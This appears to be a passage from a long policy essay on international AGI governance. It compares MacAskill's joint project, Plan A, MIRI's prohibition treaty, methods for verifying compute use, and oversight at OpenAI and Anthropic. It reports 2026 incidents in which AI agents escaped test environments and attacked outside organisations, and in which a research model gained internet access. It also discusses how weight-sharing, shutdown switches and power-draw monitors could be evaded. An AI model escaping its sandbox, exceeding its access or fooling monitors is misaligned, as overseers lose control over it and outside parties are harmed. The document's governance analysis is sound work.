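Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved and could check that the model could not automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times the consortium's. Countries outside the project that accepted the limit would be "in good standing" and would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would bar countries that refused from all AI-related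 trade with them.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he wants the project to have a big enough lead to pause at critical moments. He expects most safety research to happen after AI systems can do much of it themselves, so a pause at that stage would be more useful than an equally long one now. Speeding up AGI would be a bad trade, though, if the project then failed to pause.

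The project would also be expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the eight smaller founders would together pay $150 billion for a run of that size and $1.5 trillion for one ten times larger.

The United States would get help with these costs, foreign researchers who might refuse to work for a purely American project, and first claim on advanced chips. If it went ahead alone, its allies could withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI or build a competitor, as European countries did when they created Airbus to challenge Boeing. MacAskill admits that such threats seem unlikely today. He thinks they would become more plausible if leaders believed an intelligence explosion was close, but that American leaders are more likely to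 see AI as a very important but otherwise ordinary technology. In that case, the strongest argument for joining would be help with the costs.

### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to countries and companies, but only countries could vote.

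Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass any of them alone, and none could pass without it because all other members together hold at most 48%. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include limits on the alignment target, the deployment of a model and the release of its weights. If every share carries a vote, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, which is close to Intelsat's 12.5. The eight other founders hold 15%, which would be just enough if they all agreed.

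The result changes if companies buy the shares, because company shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and would reach two-thirds by itself.

| How the shares count | American share of the total | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries own and vote all the shares | 52% | No |
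| Companies own 23%, which still counts in the total | 52% | No |
| Companies own 23%, which does not count | 67.5% | Yes |
| The 10% for countries in good standing does not count either | 77.6% | Yes |

In the third case, the United States would fall below two-thirds if other countries bought more than one percentage point of the 23% on sale, or more than 11 points if the 10% for countries in good standing did not count. The problem could also exist from the first day, since the project would sell the 23% in stages. Before it sold any, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 shares already assigned, just over two-thirds.

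As a second safeguard in MacAskill's summary, two-thirds of the founders must also consent to major decisions. With nine founders, that means the United States and at least five others, so any four of the smaller founders could block a decision. The strength of this safeguard depends on how independent the smaller founders are. If each of the eight had a 60% chance of resisting an American abuse, and they decided separately, the chance that at least four would resist would be about 83%. If American pressure lowered each country's chance to 40%, the chance that at least four would resist would fall to about 41%.

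The draft treaty attached to the plan makes votes proportional to equity and gives companies no votes, but it does not specify whether company equity still counts toward the total. Nor does it specify whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. It requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and omits the founders' consent. If non-voting shares did not count, that consent would be the only check on the United States, and without it the United States could make major decisions alone, including amending the treaty.

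These are probably oversights in a rough draft and would be easy to correct. The treaty could include the founders' consent and keep non-voting equity in the total. It could also copy Intelsat by requiring a fixed share of votes in addition to the American ones, a requirement that selling shares to companies could not weaken.

### Whether the safeguards would restrain the host

Votes matter only if the United States obeys them, and half the project's compute would be in that country. MacAskill therefore proposes giving the leaders of all founding countries access to switches that can shut down the data centres, and giving each country part of the encrypted model weights. The draft treaty mentions neither safeguard.

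For the weights, he suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method of dividing a secret so that only a large enough group can recover it. The idea is easiest to see with a straight line. Two points fix the line, but a single point leaves infinitely many lines possible. To require six founders out of nine, engineers could encrypt the weights with a key, k, and hide k in a curve with five randomly chosen coefficients:

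f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

Each founder would receive one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore k, while five reveal nothing about k.

This protects a stored model very well, but a model has to be decrypted to run. While it runs, its weights are normally in the chips' memory, and half of those chips are in the United States. A government that controlled the buildings could try to copy the weights from that memory without any other founder's part of the key. Chips that hid the weights even from their operator would make this harder, if the founders trusted whoever made them.

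The switches have a similar problem. If they work by sending a command to stop, soldiers could cut the cables before anyone sent it. Data centres that run only while they keep receiving permission, as in Bostrom's proposal, would be better, because cutting the cables would shut them down. To keep them running, the host would have to forge the permission or alter the chips. Sastry and colleagues think hardware controls are probably harder to tamper with than software, but they call this kind of enforcement highly speculative and warn that it may create new security holes. An AGI that obeyed the host could help the host find them.

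In footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept shared switches. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the other founders destroyed all the chips on their territory, the United States would still have half of the project's compute. If the project were ten times larger than anything that would otherwise exist, that half would be five times the compute the United States would have had for a training run without the project. The allies would have paid to increase the United States' lead and would be unable to reverse the increase.

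The allies could still refuse to supply new chip-making equipment, but that would have little effect on the chips already installed. The safeguards would be most useful before the project built AGI, while the United States still needed its partners and a takeover would take time. They would be least reliable just after AGI was built, when the temptation to take over would be greatest.

Strong shutdown switches also make unjustified shutdowns more likely. If each of nine founders could shut the project down alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake or for selfish reasons, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would be about 9% per year. Requiring three founders to act together would make unjustified shutdowns very rare, but it would also make it easier for the United States to prevent a justified one by winning over enough allies.

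### Bureaucracy, leaks and exclusion

MacAskill worries that a joint project would be slow and badly run, and could then fall behind competitors or make a mistake that lets an AI take over. He proposes letting the United States make ordinary decisions alone. This should keep the project moving, but it gives up some of the shared control that justifies a joint project. The list of major decisions does not include who guards the data centres or who maintains the switches, so the United States could presumably decide both by itself.

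More members also mean more people who could leak the technology. Intelsat gave its members all the technical information, which would be reckless with AGI. In a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reply recommends keeping membership small, requiring strong security from companies and governments, and giving founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. It adds that countries inside the project would have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves and perhaps release it to everyone. That is plausible for Germany or Japan, which are not close to the frontier, but less convincing for China, which already has strong developers and would have to give up its largest training runs for a minority stake in a US-controlled project.

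Most countries would have very little influence. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, but the shares set aside for countries in good standing would give it only about 0.9% of the equity. The eight smaller founders would average 1.9% each. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so India would have to buy one. MacAskill may be right that nothing fairer is feasible, but that would only give India a reason to prefer the plan to exclusive American control, not to a world in which several companies compete to sell it AI.

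Since first writing the plan, MacAskill has become less sure that a joint project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. According to a later summary, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Forethought studied the idea mainly as a safer alternative to a project run by the United States alone, not necessarily as the ideal path.

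He still wants people to work out the details now, in case some event suddenly makes governments willing to build AGI together. Intelsat's negotiators had two years to agree on voting rules, but governments frightened by a sudden advance in AI might have only a few months.

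## Proposals to limit or halt development by agreement

Governments with only a few months to act might find it easier to agree to prohibit some AI development than to run a joint project. They would not have to divide up shares or choose a site, but they would need a limit that inspectors can check.

In 2023 OpenAI suggested an international agency to inspect AI projects above a threshold of capability or computing resources. The agency could also require audits, test systems against safety standards, and restrict how developers deploy and secure them. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. Smaller models would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide for itself what an AI may say. This narrow scope should make it easier for governments with very different politics to join.

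OpenAI's proposed yearly limit on the growth of AI capabilities would slow development, which inspections alone would not do. The limit would be hard to enforce because AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike the uranium that nuclear inspectors can weigh. OpenAI thought tracking compute and energy use could help, and most later plans rely on compute.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project released the most detailed plan for an agreed slowdown, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues wrote it as a story about what governments should do, and call their recommendation Plan A. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence, and delay building it until 2040. The group does not predict that this will happen. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo discussed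 his latest odds: 18% for Plan A, up from 15% before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and 20% for an American race at full speed, down from 30%.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human minds and put those systems to work on alignment. The systems stay in guarded data centres in case they are not trustworthy.

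The deal depends on publishing research. Data centres that train models would publish everything they do, so outsiders could see who was breaking the rules and warn about dangerous methods. Publication would also reveal the leading companies' algorithms, helping dozens of companies in several countries catch up. No single government could then seize all the frontier AI by nationalising its own companies. The chance to catch up would also give China a reason to join. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

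Letting others catch up takes a lot of chips, and those chips would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this build-up "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. If the world's compute grew a hundredfold under the deal, a final sprint to superintelligence that would have taken a year might take five weeks.

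Plan A includes a safeguard called "mutually assured compute destruction". Each government would have switches that could destroy the new data centres, leaving roughly the chips that existed before the deal. In case someone sabotaged the switches, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Each side could then easily capture the other's data centres in a conflict, so the owners would probably destroy their own first. Kokotajlo considers this less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres. He says Plan A could work without the safeguard, but at greater risk.

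However, destroying the chips would not fully restore the old situation. Companies would still know the algorithms they had published, and might have copies of much better models. They could therefore do more with the remaining chips than they could have in 2029, and a new race would start closer to superintelligence.

### Covert projects and the case against stopping

The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would lead to many of the rest. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb implies that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would advance seven or eight times more slowly than one with all the chips. According to Alexander, the group estimates that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

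But the people running a secret project could read everyone else's research. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while in use. Such a discovery would greatly help anyone with hidden chips, and it would undermine safety tests done before a model's release.

Alexander favors slowing down over stopping, partly because chips can be hidden and agreements tend to collapse. A deal with a 5% chance of failing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous systems cheaper to train, until a few scattered computers were enough and inspectors could no longer find them. Alexander therefore thinks the two countries should use the time to solve alignment within a decade or two.

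These are good reasons to use a halt well, but they do not show that adding chips is wise. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan proposed restricting the supply of compute and letting algorithms improve more slowly, which the participant thought might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. It would also leave less compute available for rapid AI development if the deal failed. But it would give developing countries and smaller companies less chance to catch up, so it would do less to spread power.

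### Who settles a dispute

In the scenario, Chinese regulators see no problem with the new learning method and American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and eventually both agree to a ban. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a treaty should give countries a better way to settle disputes, and that before making their economies so easy to cripple, both governments would want to know what happens when they disagree.

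The critic adds in a later comment that nobody would know exactly when to destroy the compute. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government might also use the switches to weaken a rival that depends more on AI. Suppose two economies are the same size, but one depends on AI for 40% of its output and the other for 20%. If both lost all their AI, the second would be a third larger than the first.

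One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. That may be true, but it would help to keep disputed methods banned by default until both governments approve them. Either government could then delay progress for selfish reasons, but neither would need to threaten the other's data centres to prevent a risk.

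### How inspectors would check

Inspectors need to find the chips and then determine whether they are being used for training, which creates or improves a model, or inference, which runs a finished model to answer questions. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange results, while a much smaller group can answer a question. Slow connections between groups of chips would therefore make a data centre very inefficient for training but still useful for inference.

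Inspectors could also check what the chips compute. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes sampled recomputation as one way to show that chips run only permitted models. An operator logs each question and answer, and inspectors rerun a random sample on chips they trust. If 1% of the entries were false, and rerunning an entry always exposed a false one, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Plan A would begin with checks on inference and add checks on training later. Lui warns against relying on inference checks alone, because checking that training stays within agreed limits, although technically harder, would allow some training to continue.

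Recomputation cannot find work that the operator leaves out of the log, but a chip's electricity use might reveal it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current with a coil outside the chip. He fitted a detection model only to permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When he alternated training with declared inference, a continuous monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

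The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site monitoring 100,000 chips separately would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings or ignore brief alarms. Worse, if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record what normal work looks like, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. Someone trustworthy would have to supervise that recording.

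Alexander thinks the monitoring technology for Plan A could be ready in one or two years. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that a pause on training before then would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, so signing a treaty would mean giving up much less. Other uses of AI may remain hard to police. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, outlines workable ways to verify international agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

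Companies could start disclosing how they use compute before any treaty. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that they report how much goes to research and how much to customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. Kokotajlo's rule suggests that this research would slow to a little over half its previous speed. If the company's total compute then grew to 3.3 times its original size, capabilities research would have as much compute as before, so an agreement would also have to limit the total. Dean and Larsen consider basic audits too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

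### Prohibition

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, goes further than Plan A. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, while smaller runs would need neither. Some existing models exceed the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations. People could keep using such models but could not train successors on that scale. The Multinational AGI Consortium's moratorium has the same limit but exempts the consortium's own laboratory.

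No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the banned level. Fifty such sets of chips could reach it in a month if they were combined with no loss of efficiency, so inspectors would also have to look for small sites working together.

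Better algorithms could make even small training runs dangerous, so the agreement would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help inspectors find violations. The coalition could respond with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a project if those failed. Scher and colleagues insist on worldwide enforcement. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before China caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

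In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes capping the compute used to run AI as well as to train it. A training cap does not stop a company from running thousands of copies of an existing model at great speed, but an operating cap might. Governments would enforce both caps through law and through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would also be strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been careless. Aguirre would still encourage powerful AI tools that remain under human control.

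In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to ban superintelligent AI now instead of waiting for another warning shot. An accident might make a ban politically easier, as the attack on Hugging Face probably has, but governments can't choose how severe it is, and a later one could leave them unable to impose a ban.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited that attack as one reason for a bill they announced in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced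 AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). The bill has not become law.

Because it uses the word "match", this proposal would ban AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that some current models already qualify as AGI. A system's capabilities make it dangerous, but developers often discover them only after training. With a compute limit, developers know in advance what they may do, but the limit also covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones that need little compute.

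| Proposal | Limit | Enforcement | Who may lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inspectorate | A threshold of capability or compute | Inspections, audits and restrictions on deployment | Left open |
| Plan A | A capability ceiling that rises over time | Monitored chips, and destruction of data centres as a last resort | The United States and China, by bargaining |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ operations for training, with approval needed above 10²² | Monitored chips, research bans, sanctions and disruption | A council that starts with the United States and China |
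| Aguirre's caps | Compute for training and for operation | Law, chip security and liability | "Humanity as a whole" |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Human-level general ability, or the ability to disempower humanity | Up to 20 years in prison | Congress, by changing the law |

### Punishing defectors in advance

Sanctions and prison sentences would hardly deter someone from breaking an AI agreement if they expected a superintelligence to put them beyond the reach of any government. Manheim (2026) suggests in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* that the superintelligence itself could punish the violator. Companies and countries would declare publicly that anyone who gains by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future system would probably learn of the declaration from its training data. If it shared ordinary human values, it might refuse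 to reward the people who had broken the agreement to create it.

Suppose a defector gains g if the system obeys and loses fg if the system punishes, where f is the size of the penalty relative to the gain. If q is the probability of punishment, breaking the agreement is a bad bet when

q > 1/(1 + f).

If the penalty equals the gain, a person must see more than a 50% chance (q) that the system will enforce the declaration to be deterred, but 17% is enough if the penalty is five times the gain. The declaration could therefore deter someone who was far from certain that the system would enforce it.

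A developer who had solved technical alignment could train the system to obey and ignore the declaration, so the threat is weakest against a competent group planning to seize power. Manheim replies that even its creators could not trust a system that disregards earlier commitments. This reply is less convincing if obedience is the one thing the creators have managed to instil. However, the declaration would require almost no resources, and Manheim presents it as an addition to a treaty, not a replacement.

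### How much say the public would have

Two governments could agree to the halt MIRI proposes without consulting anyone else. The agreement's council can admit other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. The draft agreement would therefore involve close collaboration between rivals but little democracy.

Plan A also gives most countries little power. Alexander describes them as observers with almost no vote, though they would get access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. People outside government could at least see what was happening. Kokotajlo points out that a supreme court cannot stop a president from using AI unlawfully if it does not know how the president's systems were trained or what they are doing. Publishing this information would make courts, parliaments and journalists more effective,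 but would not give them a vote on the capability ceiling.

The need for public consent grows at the end of the plan. Around 2040, once the two countries were confident in alignment, they would give AI systems the final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, while humans continued to make ordinary policy. Two leaders could hardly make such a large constitutional change legitimately by themselves.

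The Sanders–Casar bill has the clearest democratic procedure because it would go through an elected legislature, but it would bind only one country. Its sponsors would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. An October AP-NORC poll, cited by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, again found that most Americans (64%) think AI is developing too fast, but people can hold that view without supporting a permanent ban.

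A halt arguably needs less public consent than the creation of superintelligence, because a later government can lift it. Aguirre would let humanity as a whole decide whether to go further, but does not specify a voting procedure. One solution would be to let governments impose an emergency halt quickly but require approval from legislatures or a global assembly to end it.

### Hidden work, powerful enforcers and the end of a halt

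Limits make secret work more valuable, because a hidden project can overtake everyone who obeys them. This is a bigger problem for a halt than for Plan A, where legal projects keep advancing and may stay ahead. But a project with many employees is difficult to keep secret. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance per year of exposing it, someone would almost certainly do so within a year. With 50 people, the chance would be about 39%. People in a police state would be less willing to talk, and if AI did the research, fewer people would know about the project.

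Participants in the AI Futures Project's discussion also disagreed about whether publishing research is safe. One feared that someone would publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superintelligence, and wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances. Another asked what would happen if only Washington and Beijing discovered such an algorithm, since each could run it secretly and neither could tell whether the other had. Secrecy would keep a dangerous method from more people, but the two governments most tempted to use it would still have it. One of the plan's authors also worried that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

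The second objection is that enforcers would gain too much power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A would leave customers' use of AI as private as it is now. But the critique of *AI 2040* points out that the equipment for checking inference would give governments physical access to people's questions and the AI's answers. Under the plan's caps, only about a millionth of the permitted inference compute would come with a firm promise to keep no records. A co-author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal.

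Another reader argued that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar one that leaves power with the people carrying it out, and that they will prefer to keep the power. For example, the two governments could keep the inspections but drop the privacy rules. This would be harder if the equipment could check a model without revealing anyone's questions, because the governments would have to replace the equipment before they could spy. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement could also help authoritarian governments, but they think the present course is more dangerous.

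The third objection is that a halt might never end. The halt in MIRI's draft would last until superintelligence can be developed safely, possibly for decades, and two governments would largely decide when that point had been reached. A fixed end date would be worse, since alignment may take longer than anyone expects. But requiring experts to agree unanimously could make a temporary halt permanent. If 12 experts judged independently and each had a 90% chance of approving a safe method, all 12 would approve it only 28% of the time. Requiring approval from at least ten would raise that to 89%.

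## Whether governance structures have changed how companies behave

Requiring ten experts to approve a method protects people only if the developer obeys a refusal. Leading AI companies have already faced a few tests of whether they will accept such limits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given people outside management power over who sits on the board and let evaluators into their offices, and governments have begun to use legal powers over them. If structure determines safety, these arrangements should have changed what the companies did when caution put them at a disadvantage.

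### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI began as a non-profit and in 2019 set up a business that could raise money from investors, whose profits were capped. The non-profit's board controlled the business and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. The board could dismiss the chief executive if making money conflicted with the mission.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

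OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but it could not stop the staff from taking their knowledge to Microsoft, which would have left it governing a company without employees. The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The old board was also poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said it had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

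In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different version in October. The business lost its cap on profits and became a public benefit corporation, which must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the equity and the power to appoint and remove directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The non-profit probably kept control in part because the two attorneys general had influence over the restructuring.

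### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust for decisions with consequences far beyond the company. The five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The 2023 design also entitled them to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

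Anthropic's preliminary prospectus from October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), largely rules out investors replacing a cautious board after the flotation that the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, which covers the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public can never have more than 49.9% of that vote, however many shares it buys. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

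Anthropic's governance structure protects the company from impatient shareholders but does much less to protect other people from the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a training run was too dangerous, they would have to persuade or replace their directors, and the board would then have to instruct the managers. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. None is an AI researcher by profession, so they rely on others to interpret technical evidence.

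The Trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. In early October 2026, the Trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. With three directors on each side, he could therefore have outvoted the Trust's directors until the trustees filled the seat. The Trust's agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what it would take to dissolve the Trust.

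There is no public record of the trustees overruling management, so the Trust has had no test comparable to OpenAI's in 2023. Outsiders cannot tell whether management already does what the trustees want, the trustees persuade it in private, or the trustees have little influence.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, with OpenAI's agents attacking one and Anthropic's attacking three.

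OpenAI and Anthropic reacted differently at first. OpenAI immediately suspended the riskiest work on its research computers, and later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these measures to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said a pause was unnecessary while its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company stopped altogether.

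OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run that used tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute used by the work it covers. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a company that took this extra compute from a fixed supply would slow its research by about 8% at most. Companies can probably accept that slowdown without anyone forcing them to.

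The August measures did not prevent another failure. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a particular step is safe. It reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release. A safety case gives reviewers specific claims to reject, but OpenAI still decides whether the argument is good enough.

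OpenAI's August account attributes the first pause to an attack and a test result, which might have alarmed a company with any structure. It doesn't credit the Foundation or its safety committee, though they may have played a part. Anthropic also became more cautious as the evidence accumulated. In September, Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had been its own. By December, Anthropic had postponed its next large pretraining run until at least January 2027 and introduced a 14-day wait before researchers may use a newly trained frontier model, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

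Some employees thought all this was far too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called its culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

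Employees can restrain a company by leaving, but the effect depends on how many leave. In 2023, hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to quit and got the board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman within five days. An employee who resigns alone sends the public a signal but leaves the company with one fewer internal critic. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio nevertheless urged safety-minded staff to leave. If only the most worried people follow that advice, those who stay will be less likely to object to the next risky step.

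### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman promised in September matters. The Hugging Face incident arose long before the model was finished, so the usual tests shortly before release could not have caught it. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and do no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

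In October, six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, began working at Anthropic. Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto over their conclusions. METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when its review (METR, 2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

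In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies have a motive to get such judgements wrong, and outsiders could not have challenged this one as well without inside access.

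Readers still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible precaution in a race, and it shows how a race can limit public oversight even when a company willingly gives evaluators access. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew how much was missing.

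OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November, but on narrower terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A researcher outside the programme told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

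Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. The rules on what Apollo can publish are stricter for conversations than for documents. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. By December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced Apollo's assignment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

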